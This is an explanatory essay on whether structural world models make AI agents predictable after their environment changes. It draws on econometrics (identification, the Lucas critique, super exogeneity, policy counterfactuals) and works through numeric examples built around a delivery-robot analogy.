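# Do structural world models keep an AI agent's behaviour predictable after its environment changes?

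## The question and the terms it needs

A world model is an AI agent's model of how its environment changes over time and responds to the agent's actions. Some AI researchers hope that an agent with a good world model will go on behaving predictably when its environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot learned its rounds in a city where the bridge over the river is free, and it nearly always crosses by the bridge. Its owner then sends it to a city where the bridge has a toll. The robot may pay the toll or take a longer road. Whether its model still gives the right cost for each route is a separate question from whether somebody outside the robot, such as its developer or a safety inspector, can predict which route it will take.

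In the first city, the robot may have learned only that trips over the bridge have a low cost. Or it may have learned that a trip's cost is driving time plus fees, and that the bridge fee is zero. Both lessons lead to the same predictions while the bridge is free. Once there is a toll, their predictions differ, because only the second model has a fee term that can be set to the toll. Economists were working on this problem in the 1940s, and AI researchers have since borrowed much of their vocabulary.

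### A market with two equations

A structural model describes the mechanisms that produce the data and is meant to stay valid when some of those mechanisms change. A reduced-form model describes how the observed variables move together, without making claims about the mechanisms.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, work through a coffee market that shows the difference in small numbers. Let q be the quantity that households buy and p the price in dollars:

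q = 19 − 1.8p + u (households buy less when the price is high)

p = 0.5q + v (sellers charge more when demand is high)

The disturbances u and v stand for everything else that moves demand or price. They are independent and average zero, with variances of 3 and 1. On average, then, p is half of q, so q = 19 − 0.9q, which gives sales of 10 units at a price of $5.

An analyst who has never seen these equations, but has a long record of weekly prices and sales, can fit a straight line to the data and get roughly q = 10.86 − 0.17p. Households actually cut back by 1.8 units for every extra dollar, but the line is nearly flat because the record combines two effects that almost cancel. Households bought less coffee when sellers' higher costs raised the price, and more when their own demand raised it.

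This line describes the record accurately. For weeks when the price happened to be $7, it gives average sales of 9.66 units, as does the two-equation model.

Then the government fixes the price at $7. This replaces the sellers' equation with p = 7. The households' equation does not change, so sales will average 19 − 1.8 × 7 = 6.4 units. The fitted line still predicts 9.66, about 50% more than households will buy. It is too high because a $7 price in the old record was a sign of strong demand, with u about 3.3 above its average, and a price set by the government is not. Balke and Pearl point out that the same failure occurs in physical systems with no people in them, which distinguishes it from the Lucas critique, the 1976 argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

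In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) stated the general rule that a forecaster needs only the joint probability distribution of the variables as long as no structural parameter changes between the observation and forecast periods. When one does change, the forecaster has to know the structural parameters to apply the change to them.

Koopmans also showed that writing down two equations is not enough by itself. He imagined a prankster who adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the true supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. With the coffee numbers, the sham demand equation is about q = 12.67 − 0.53p plus a disturbance. It slopes downward, as a demand curve should, and every week in the record satisfies it, but it gives the wrong quantity under the price control, 8.93.

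| Model | Average sales, old record | Old weeks with a price of $7 | Government fixes the price at $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True demand and pricing equations | 10 | 9.66 | 6.40 |
| Sham demand equation, true pricing equation | 10 | 9.66 | 8.93 |
| Fitted line | 10 | 9.66 | 9.66 |

To tell the true demand equation from the prankster's mixture of supply and demand, the analyst has to know something that is not in the record of prices and sales. In one of Koopmans's examples the good is a crop, and rainfall affects its supply but does not appear in the demand equation. Any mixture of the two equations would include rainfall, so the analyst could rule it out as the demand equation. The analyst could also rule out a mixture if there were grounds to assume that u and v are independent, because the mixture would violate that assumption. Economists call this the identification problem. Many models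 are consistent with the same data, and only restrictions on the models can narrow them down. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts the formal treatment of this problem among the major achievements of twentieth-century econometrics.

"Reduced form" also has a stricter textbook sense. Koopmans used it for the result of solving the structural equations so that each variable the model explains stands alone on the left, with only outside or past variables and disturbances on the right. For coffee sales that gives q = 10 + (u − 1.8v)/1.9. The 1.9 mixes the slopes of both equations, so this version also fails once the government takes over the pricing. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, knows of no other formal definition and calls most current uses of the term wrong or incoherent. He has a point, since the uses conflict. Athey and Imbens (2016),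 in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, report it as a label for methods that estimate the causal effect of policies already in place somewhere, whereas the fitted coffee line is not meant to show a causal effect.

Here the term has the broad meaning given above, which covers both the fitted line and most machine-learning predictors. According to *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019), the only substantive assumptions most such methods need are that the observations are independent and that the training and test data have the same joint distribution. A price control or a toll breaks the second assumption.

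### Interventions and shifts

AI researchers usually write structural models in a form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the second author of the coffee example, did much to develop. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a standard definition. A structural causal model consists of a set V of observed variables, a set U of unobserved ones, a probability distribution P over U, and a set F of functions, one for each variable in V. Each function gives its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the unobserved noise. For the robot in the first city, a small model of this kind might read:

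toll := 0

traffic := g(hour, noise)

minutes := f(route, traffic, noise)

cost := w × minutes, plus the toll if the route uses the bridge

The sign := means that the right side determines the left side and not the other way round. The variable w is the value of a minute to the owner.

Bellot and colleagues also require that the causes never run in a circle. The coffee market breaks that condition, since price and quantity determine each other at the same moment. Haavelmo (2015), *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a conference paper from 1954, describes a version without the circle. Sellers first set today's price from yesterday's price and the day's news, such as a report on the threat of war. Buyers then respond to the price and to the same news. The causes run one way, but a line fitted to price and quantity would still mislead, because the news affects both.

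An intervention replaces one mechanism, or fixes one variable, and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. The usual notation is do(toll = 3), which means deleting the equation for the toll, writing toll := 3 in its place, and keeping the rest. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) traces the idea to econometric papers by Haavelmo in 1943 and by Robert Strotz and Herman Wold in 1960. According to *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013), the equations are called structural because they contain the information needed to model interventions. The fitted coffee line lacks this information because it doesn't show which part belongs to the sellers and which to the households, so there is no separate equation to delete.

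An environment shift is a change in one or more mechanisms between when the agent trained, or the analyst estimated a model, and when the agent or model is used. Bellot and colleagues define a shift on a variable as a difference between the two environments in its function or the distribution of its noise. A single intervention on the toll is a shift, but the second city may also have a different rush hour, which changes g, and worse weather, which changes the noise in f.

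### Models inside agents

The robot's world model may not match the city. Bellot and colleagues write M for the causal model that describes the real environment and M with a hat for the one that guides the agent.

A world model is explicit if a person can read its parts, such as equations or program code. It is implicit if it is encoded only in a trained network or in the agent's behaviour. Papers define these terms differently. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) is close to the usage here, treating hand-built simulators as explicit and learned networks as implicit. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) counts a model as explicit if it simulates future steps, so a neural network that nobody can read could qualify. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, uses "implicit" for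 systems that go directly from what they see and read to an action.

Explicit and structural are different properties. A table in the robot's memory with the entry "bridge: cheap" is readable, but it records only a correlation. A network could encode the separate mechanisms behind a trip's cost in a form that no one can read. The agents now built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly unreadable. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that they often hold pieces of a world model, but these are usually scattered across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and control code, where they are hard to inspect and update.

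The word "policy" has two meanings. In economic debates about policy, it is normally a rule that a government or central bank sets, such as a tax rate or a price control. In AI, it is the agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does. Economists who model individual choice also speak of "policy functions" in the AI sense, and *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) matches the "policy network" of the Go program AlphaGo to such a function. In the robot example, "the policy changed" could mean that the city introduced a toll or that the robot began to take another road. From here on, "policy" means only the authority's rule, and "decision rule" means the mapping from what a person, a firm or an AI agent observes to what it does.

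### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting predictable behaviour from agents with structural world models runs as follows.

1. A structural model stays accurate after an environment shift, because the mechanisms that did not change still hold and the model's user can replace the one that did.
2. An agent built on such a model chooses its actions by it.
3. Its choices therefore follow from the model and the agent's goal.
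4. An observer who knows both the model and the goal can forecast the choices.

Someone enters the new toll into the robot's model, or the robot reads it off a sign. The robot then works out the cost of each route and takes the cheaper one. An inspector who has a copy of the model and knows that the robot's goal is to keep costs down can work out which route it will take before it leaves the depot.

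Few authors set out all four steps together, but several support the conclusion. Bellot and colleagues attribute to earlier writers on AI safety the claim that the design of world models matters for making AI systems behave predictably and safely, and they believe their own results help to justify it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee, relative to a world model, that it meets a safety specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, so that the agents stay reliable outside fixed environments.

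The first step concerns the accuracy of a model and the last concerns an observer's ability to predict behaviour, and either can hold without the other. If a robot's model omits the bridge toll and it keeps taking the bridge every morning at its owner's expense, its behaviour is very easy to predict. A robot with a flawless model of the second city may still surprise an inspector who does not know how much its owner values a minute. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, makes a related point that predictive accuracy is not enough to establish that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through what the agent observes and remembers, how it evaluates its options, and how it carries them out.

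## The Lucas critique, step by step

In the coffee market example, we assumed that the price control replaced the sellers' equation and left the households' equation unchanged. That could easily be wrong. If households expected the government to lift the control within a month, many would put off buying, and sales at $7 would drop below 6.4 units. The demand equation would then have changed along with the pricing equation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that policy changes routinely have this effect on the equations in the large models that governments used to compare monetary and fiscal policies. Economists call his argument the Lucas critique.

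### From expectations to equations

The large models consisted of equations fitted to past data, with separate equations for household spending, business investment, wages and prices. Each equation summarised the decision rules of many people. The spending equation, for instance, described how much households had spent at different levels of income.

A sensible decision rule depends on what people expect. A household will spend more of a pay rise it expects to keep than of a one-off bonus of the same size. These expectations depend on the regime. If a government starts cutting taxes in every recession, people will eventually count on the next cut. So a new regime changes people's expectations and therefore their decision rules, and the equations fitted under the old regime stop describing what people do.

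More data would not help, because Lucas's objection applies even if the analyst knows the old equations exactly. He argued that a policy change alters the true equations.

Lucas called the forecasters' short-term success "unquestioned" and expected it to grow. But he denied that this success was evidence that the models could evaluate policies, and he pointed to what forecasters did. They refitted their equations often and made little use of data from before 1947. If an equation had forecast too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error.

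Lucas compared this practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which every coefficient takes a small random step each period. One step hardly matters, so a forecaster who keeps updating the coefficients predicts the next quarter well. But the steps add up, so uncertainty about the coefficients grows without limit with the forecast horizon, and the same forecaster may have no idea how the economy would behave over twenty years under a different tax system. Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people adjusting their decision rules.

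Some policies make even the short-term forecasts inaccurate. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that the drop in their after-tax income won't last, so they cut their spending only a little. The share of after-tax income that they spend therefore jumps at once.

Economists had known of the general problem since the 1930s, when Ragnar Frisch discussed it as "autonomy". *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) found that two founders of econometrics, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had addressed it in the 1950s but thought such changes in structure were infrequent. Lucas claimed that they are systematic.

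### A supplement to income

Lucas was most confident about the example of household spending. He started from Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven income they actually expect. If a dollar next period is worth β dollars now, then

permanent income = (1 − β) × (income now + β × income expected next period + β² × income expected the period after + …)

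Households have to forecast the later terms. Suppose that income consists of a slowly moving part and temporary blips, and that a household sees only the total. The economist John Muth had shown that the best forecast for every future period is then the same weighted average of present and past income, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each step back. Since β + β² + β³ + … multiplied by (1 − β) equals β, permanent income is (1 − β) times today's income plus β times that average. Multiplying by k gives the spending equation:

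c(t) = k(1 − β) y(t) + kβ(1 − λ) × [y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …]

Here c is spending and y is income. An econometrician who didn't know Friedman's or Muth's work could find this equation by trial and error, and it would forecast well under the old regime.

If k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, the first coefficient is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the second is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.342. Today's income appears in both parts of the equation, so an extra $100 today raises the forecast of today's spending by $4.50 + $34.20 = $38.70.

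Now the government announces that it will pay every household an extra $100 per period for ever. Every term in the formula for permanent income rises by $100, so permanent income does too, and households immediately spend 0.9 × $100 = $90 more. The fitted equation forecasts that spending will be $38.70 higher in the first period, $59.22 higher in the second and $71.53 higher in the third, approaching $90 only gradually as more periods of higher income enter the average.

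If the government announces a single payment of $100 instead, only the first term goes up. Permanent income rises by 0.05 × 100 = $5, and spending rises by 0.9 × 5 = $4.50. The fitted equation again forecasts $38.70, because it has no variable for what households know about next year.

The error from the permanent payment dies out in time, but Lucas showed that an error can persist when the supplement grows at a constant rate. Suppose it starts at $100 and households know it will grow by 2% a period. Permanent income rises by 5/(1 − 0.95 × 1.02), or about $161, and spending by $145. The fitted equation's forecast is far too low at first, and even in the long run it is only about 60% of the true rise.

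| Supplement, announced in advance | True rise in spending, first period | Forecast of the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 every period | $90.00 | $38.70 |
| $100 once | $4.50 | $38.70 |
| $100, growing by 2% a period | $145.16 | $38.70 |

In these cases the fitted equation goes wrong because households know something about the future that can't be inferred from past income. A policy can also change the coefficients. In Muth's formula, (1 − λ)²/λ equals the variance of the lasting changes in income divided by the variance of the blips. For λ = 0.6 this ratio is 0.27. Suppose the government starts making random payments and deductions that average zero and double the variance of the blips. The ratio halves, and λ rises to about 0.70. Households now treat a smaller share of any change in their income as lasting, so an extra $100 of ordinary income raises spending by about $30.50 in the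 first period, down from $38.70.

The econometrician's forecasts fail because the household plans ahead and has a good model of its own income. If the household followed the fitted equation out of habit, it would spend what the econometrician forecast, whatever the government announced. An inspector's predictions of a delivery robot's routes could fail in the same way if they are based on its past routes. A robot with a better model of tolls will change its routes sooner when a toll is introduced.

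### Tax credits and inflation

Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much US firms would invest in response to various tax changes, and Lucas regarded their work as the best of its kind. They implicitly assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But when governments use an investment tax credit to fight a recession, they make it temporary so that firms hurry to invest before it ends.

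How long a firm expects the credit to last affects what its machines will be worth. With a 10% credit, a $100 machine costs $90. If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers will also pay $90 for a new machine, which holds down the value of a used one. If the credit will be gone by then, they will have to pay $100, and the firm has made a gain by buying early. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

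1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Here r is the cost of capital, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, q is the chance that a credit comes in next year if there is none now, and p is the chance that an existing credit continues. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. A credit that almost never comes but then stays for good (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. A credit that comes often and never lasts (q = 1, p = 0) gives 1.99, about seven times as much. A credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times what Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implies. These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected them to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays.

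His third example was the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Ljungqvist's *Lucas Critique* (2018) calls it a classic case of mistaking a statistical relationship for a trade-off that policy can exploit. Lucas and Sargent wrote in their 1978 conference paper, *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, that the models of the late 1960s predicted the United States could keep unemployment at 4% if it accepted 4% annual inflation.

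In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product before they learn what has happened to prices in general. When their price goes up, they cannot tell whether customers want more of the product or everything has become dearer. They hedge by producing a little more. For the economy as a whole, this gives

output = trend + s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and a year of 4% inflation raises output. The data will show a reliable trade-off. But if the government aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, the difference in the brackets goes to zero and output returns to trend. The slope s can change too. Where the general price level varies a lot, sellers learn to attribute price rises to inflation and respond less to them.

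US inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and more than 14% in March 1980, while unemployment climbed to about 9% in 1975. Lucas and Sargent observed that the decade's inflationary policies should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but that the country had the highest since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". The record fits Lucas's theory, but oil prices had also shot up in late 1973, and the models left out most of the ways oil affects the economy.

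### Estimate preferences, then solve again

Lucas and his followers, who became known as the new classical economists, wanted models that could predict how decision rules would change. They looked for deep parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology and which they assumed would stay the same under a new policy. The analyst estimates these parameters under the old policy, writes down the new one, and calculates the best decision rules for people living under it.

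In the spending example, the weights on income in the present period and the two before it are 0.387, 0.205 and 0.123 in the old data. The third weight is 0.6 times the second, and each later weight shrinks by the same ratio, so λ = 0.6. All the weights add up to k, so k = 0.9. With k and λ known, the first weight gives β = 0.95. The analyst keeps k and β, which describe the households, and drops the old forecasting rule with its λ, which described their income under the old regime. Putting the announced payments into the formula for permanent income then gives the correct figures of $90 and $4.50.

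The analyst also has to know what households expect. The new classical economists mostly assumed rational expectations, Muth's term for the hypothesis that the probabilities people assign to events match the true ones. Under this assumption, the λ in the spending equation has to equal the λ calculated from the income data alone. Lucas and Sargent call such links cross-equation restrictions. An analyst can test them, and they imply that a change in the government's equation will change other equations too.

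Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, simulated a government that chooses the best investment tax credit on the assumption that firms' investment equation is fixed. Firms adjust to the credit, economists announce that the structure of the economy has changed and re-estimate the equation, and the government chooses a new credit. In most runs the policy eventually settled, but always on one that was worse than some simple fixed rule. In one run, the economy improved in the first two rounds but got worse from the third, and ended up clearly worse off than if the government had never varied the credit. In another run, each round produced bigger swings than the last.

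The new method spread slowly at first. Goutsmedt and colleagues attribute this to the heavy computation it needed and to mathematics that few economists had learned. They identify the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis as the method's main institutional base.

Lucas limited the remedy to policies that follow a stable rule which people understand. He thought no conceivable model could forecast the consequences of a string of unannounced government decisions with no pattern. Outside observers can predict people's responses only when they have grounds to think those people share their view of what is coming. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to share their plans with them.

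The same condition applies to the fourth step of the case for predictable AI agents, in which an observer forecasts an agent's choices from its model and goal. Suppose the delivery robot can buy a yearly pass for the bridge. An inspector who knows the robot's cost equation and goal still cannot predict whether it will buy the pass without knowing how long it expects the toll to last. A copy of the robot's model helps only if it includes those expectations.

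### Replies from the model builders

*Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, examines what the builders of the old models wrote in the 1970s and 1980s. Most of them accepted the critique's logic but disputed how much it mattered, whereas textbook histories tend to treat it as a fatal blow to their models. Franco Modigliani said he had no objection in principle to the idea that people react to policy, only to how the new classical economists applied it. Edmond Malinvaud thought Lucas's small models had shown only a possibility. Alan Blinder compared the critique to the textbook assumptions of statistics, which real data violate all the time without stopping econometricians from doing their work.

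Lucas and Sargent agreed with their critics that whether a given model is structural is an empirical question, but the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. When Stanley Fischer complained that nobody had demonstrated the critique's practical importance, Lucas wrote to him in November 1981 that there was a "mountain of evidence". Fischer replied that this evidence consisted of examples, not demonstrations. Blinder, Olivier Blanchard and others ran statistical tests, most of which found little change in the Phillips curve.

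The model builders had another explanation for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lawrence Klein, whose work Lucas had singled out for criticism, ran simulations on a version of the Wharton model, a large forecasting model. An ordinary change in taxes or spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein tried seven possible causes in another large model, and only the energy crisis reproduced both the high inflation and the high unemployment. On this view, the old models had failed because they lacked an energy sector, and the builders could add one.

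These simulations are good evidence that fixed decision rules could have produced the economic outcomes of the 1970s, but they cannot show that the rules stayed fixed, because the models assumed it. In a letter to Fischer in June 1982, Lucas distinguished whether changing parameters undermine policy evaluation from whether they caused the forecast errors of the 1970s. Klein and Eckstein had a strong case on the forecast errors, but it did not weaken the tax credit example, which has nothing to do with oil.

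According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Klein wanted to measure expectations by building surveys of consumers and firms into the models and estimating how the answers change over time. He objected that the new classical economists used a model to generate people's expectations and then estimated the same model from them, without checking whether those expectations were right. His approach avoids that circularity, but it requires modellers to combine thousands of different answers into a few equations, and few academics adopted it.

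### Do people notice, understand and optimise?

Lucas's examples assume that people notice a policy change, understand it and choose the best response. Malinvaud doubted that people notice a change that does not affect them directly. Modigliani expected people to respond much more to an announced tax cut than to news about growth in the money supply, because few know what money growth does. The critique still applies if only some people notice. In the spending example, if half the households know that the $100 is permanent and the other half treat it as an ordinary change in income, average spending rises by (90 + 38.70)/2, or about $64. Both the old equation and the calculation that assumes everybody knows then give the wrong answer.

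Households can notice a payment without understanding that policy has changed. Suppose the $100 arrives every period without explanation, and households take it for another of the usual fluctuations in their income. Then the old equation is right in every period, because it describes how households learned about their income under the old regime. Lucas conceded that governments can fool people some of the time, but he did not think this justified relying on the old equation. Households that misread a policy may form many different beliefs about it, and only some of those beliefs lead to the old behaviour. People may also understand an announcement but not believe it. Bennett McCallum raised this objection in 1984 to tests that used the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, which began in 1979.

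Modigliani and Benjamin Friedman complained that the new models left out learning altogether. Lucas and Sargent replied that the models could technically include it by having people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But the modeller would have to assume people's initial beliefs or estimate them from the data, and Lucas and Sargent admitted that there was almost no successful applied work of this kind.

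Evidence on whether people optimise has improved a good deal since then. In *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) ran a randomised experiment that gave French households an unexpected one-time transfer on a prepaid debit card. The transfer was 300 euros, according to Boehm and colleagues' 2023 working paper. With a card that worked much like cash, households spent 23% of the money within a month. If the periods in Lucas's example are years, his households would spend about 0.4% of a one-off payment in the first month. Even French households with plenty of money in the bank spent a high share, so a shortage of cash cannot be the whole explanation.

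Other households got a card on which unspent money expired after three weeks, and they spent 61%. The expiry date should make little difference to a household that optimises, because it can buy its groceries with the card and leave the same amount in its bank account. Boehm and colleagues conclude that people do not treat all their money as interchangeable.

Lucas's warning about old equations still holds after this result. A spending equation that contains only income gives the same forecast for both cards, and it is wrong for at least one of them. The result is a bigger problem for the remedy, which works only if people respond as the modeller calculates. An economist who knew k and β exactly and re-solved the household's problem for each card would still have missed most of the extra spending.

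## Structure is invariant only to some changes

Lucas's remedy depends on finding something that a new policy leaves unchanged. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained what to look for with the example of a car. Someone who tests the car on a flat, dry road can make an accurate table of its top speed at each throttle position. A driver who stays on that road needs only this table to hold a chosen speed. But the table will be wrong on a hill or after an engine part wears out, and it can't be used to work out the correction. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold in all these cases.

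Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it continues to hold while other parts of the system change. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a relation has it only with respect to particular changes. A table of a car's speed at each throttle setting, measured on a flat road, is still accurate when somebody else drives, but not when the car climbs a hill. A model of the petrol engine would also be accurate on the hill, but not if an electric motor replaced the engine.

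Jacob Marschak concluded in his 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* that how much an adviser has to know depends on the change under consideration. His example was a monopolist that faces a tax. To illustrate with numbers, suppose an adviser has seen only the firm's past output q and its profits, which follow the formula 8q − q². Profit is highest at an output of 4. If the government introduces a tax of $2 per unit, the adviser can subtract 2q from the formula and find that the best output falls to 3, without knowing what customers would pay or what production costs.

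With a 25% tax on sales revenue, however, the adviser now has to know the demand curve. The same profit formula fits a firm that can charge 10 − q dollars and has a unit cost of $2, and a firm that can charge 12 − q dollars and has a unit cost of $4. Under the tax, the best output is about 3.67 for the first firm and about 3.33 for the second. James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the idea that analysts need only as much structure as the decision requires.

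In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz defined equations as structural relative to a set of possible changes, so the same equations can be structural for one set and not for another.

### Super exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave econometricians a statistical version of the idea in *Exogeneity* (1983). Let y be the variable that an analyst wants to predict and z a variable that policy influences. Their joint distribution always splits into two parts:

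P(y, z | past; a, b) = P(y | z, past; a) × P(z | past; b)

Here a and b are lists of parameters. The variable z is weakly exogenous if the analyst can work out everything of interest from a alone and no value of b rules out any value of a. It is super exogenous if, in addition, a stays the same under a stated class of interventions that change b. The analyst can then still predict y from z after any intervention in that class.

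The expected quantity of coffee bought at a given price changes when the government sets the price instead of sellers. At $7, households bought 9.66 units on average when sellers set the price, but they will buy 6.4 when the government does, even though their demand slope stays at −1.8. Haavelmo drew this distinction in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, and another participant replied that it was unclear what he meant. The two quantities would be equal if an official had picked the weekly price by lottery all along. The fitted line would then be the households' own demand equation, and it would still hold after a switch from the lottery to a fixed price, as long as the switch did not make households hoard coffee or put off buying it.

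Income in Lucas's spending equation also fails, because a government that makes income more erratic changes a as well as b.

### When reduced-form knowledge is enough

Christopher Sims raised a different objection to structural models in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980). Koopmans had identified the demand equation for a crop by assuming that rainfall does not belong in it. Sims objected that American coffee drinkers who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up before the price rises, in which case the weather belongs in the demand equation too. Once people look ahead, anything that helps them predict prices could affect both what they buy and what they sell. The builders of the large models had left hundreds of variables out of their equations, usually because they could not have estimated the equations otherwise, and Sims called these restrictions "incredible".

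He proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. A VAR needs no theory about which variable belongs in which equation. To study policy, the analyst adds just enough assumptions to pick out policy shocks, then estimates what followed them. These shocks are surprise departures from a central bank's or government's usual behaviour.

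This works if the policy being considered resembles past shocks. In *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha separated the direct effect of a policy action from its effect on people's beliefs about the regime. They called an intervention modest if its effect on beliefs is negligible, and proposed testing this by comparing the intervention with the usual run of surprises. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates by one standard deviation more than people expect, four months in a row. If each surprise has the same effect, they add up to 4. Four random surprises would partly cancel, so their sum would have a standard deviation of only 2. The intervention is therefore two standard deviations from normal, which is roughly Leeper and Zha's limit for a modest intervention. After nine such months, it would be three standard deviations from normal, and people would have good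 reason to suspect a new regime.

The limit can matter in realistic cases. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculated the best eight-quarter path of US interest rates as seen from the start of 2006, assuming that every step surprised the public. The path was well above the actual one and required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They concede that this makes the assumption of repeated surprise less credible.

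### Imitating a new rule with old shocks

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, went further. They proved that under certain conditions, the estimated effects of policy shocks are enough to predict the effects of a new policy rule, even though people know about the rule and adjust to it. Their general model has two blocks of equations:

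H_w w + H_x x + H_z z + H_ε ε = 0 (households and firms)

A_x x + A_z z + ν = 0 (the policy rule)

Each letter stands for a whole path through time. The policy instrument, such as the interest rate, is z. Outcomes the economist observes are x, and unobserved outcomes are w. Shocks from outside policy are ε, and policy shocks, which include both surprises and announcements about the future, are ν.

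The key condition is that the H coefficients do not depend on the A coefficients, which means that policy affects private behaviour only through the present and expected future path of the instrument. For example, households respond in the same way to an expected high interest rate next year whether it results from a new rule or an announced exception to the old one. Wolf calls this "instrument sufficiency" in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*. McKay and Wolf also assume that the equations for households and firms are linear.

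They introduce the result with a small model, which looks like this with round numbers:

output = next quarter's output − (interest rate − next quarter's inflation)

inflation = 0.5 × output + next quarter's inflation + cost shock

interest rate = 2 × inflation + policy shock

All figures are percentage points above or below normal. Suppose higher costs add one point to inflation in each of two quarters, and then everything returns to normal. An economist who does not know the first two equations wants to know what would have happened if the central bank had set the interest rate at 3 × inflation.

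The economist has estimated from past policy shocks that a surprise shock of 1 raises the interest rate by 0.5 and lowers inflation by 0.25 in the same quarter. A shock of 1 that the bank announces a quarter ahead has the same effects when it arrives. It also lowers inflation by about 0.31 and the interest rate by about 0.63 in the quarter of the announcement. The economist then looks for a surprise shock now and an announced shock for next quarter that together make the interest rate three times inflation in both quarters. Solving the two resulting equations gives 0.4 for each shock.

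| Experiment | Inflation in quarters 1 and 2 | Interest rate in quarters 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.625, 0.5 | 1.25, 1.0 |
| New rule, known from the start | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Old rule, with a surprise and an announcement in quarter 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Old rule, with a new surprise in each quarter | 0.5, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.2 |

The combination of shocks has the same effects as the new rule because households and firms expect the same interest rates in both cases. The last row follows Sims and Zha's older method, which uses only surprise shocks. This method gets the first quarter wrong because households still expect the old rule to return in the second quarter.

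Under these conditions, researchers can evaluate even drastic changes. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024) argue that economists can use shocks from a period when the central bank controlled inflation to evaluate a regime that puts the government's financing needs first.

### Where the result fails

The condition does not hold when people use policy to infer something they cannot see. McKay and Wolf give the example of Lucas's sellers. A new policy rule changes what they infer from a price rise, and so how they respond to it, even if the policy instrument follows the same path. In Lucas's spending example, the announced payment of $100 meets the condition because it affects households only through the payments they expect. Random payments that households cannot tell apart from other income violate it because they also change how households interpret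 a pay rise, so past shocks would be a poor guide.

Because it relies on linearity, the result applies to rules for smoothing out booms and recessions, but not to a change that moves the economy's normal state, such as a higher inflation target. If the new rule is compatible with several outcomes, the method finds one of them, which may not be the one that occurs. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, calls the condition "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". That seems right, because the condition defines when old responses carry over to a new regime, but one cannot tell from the estimated responses whether it holds.

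The result also requires data on a different kind of shock for each quarter in which the rule matters. The economist in the example needed two kinds for two quarters and would need forty for a rule that matters for forty quarters. McKay and Wolf had two published series of US interest-rate shocks, one short-lived and the other more gradual, and chose the mixture that came closest to each new rule. They tried five rules on a shock to investment and could imitate all of them quite accurately except the one that held the interest rate constant.

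In the 2026 version of their paper, Caravello and colleagues found that most published shocks can be used to estimate only the effects of short-lived changes in interest rates. They used structural models for longer-lasting changes, but only to extend the estimated effects into the future. This structure made little difference to their estimates of how much the Federal Reserve could have smoothed post-war business cycles, or how it would have acted in the Great Recession if interest rates could have gone well below zero.

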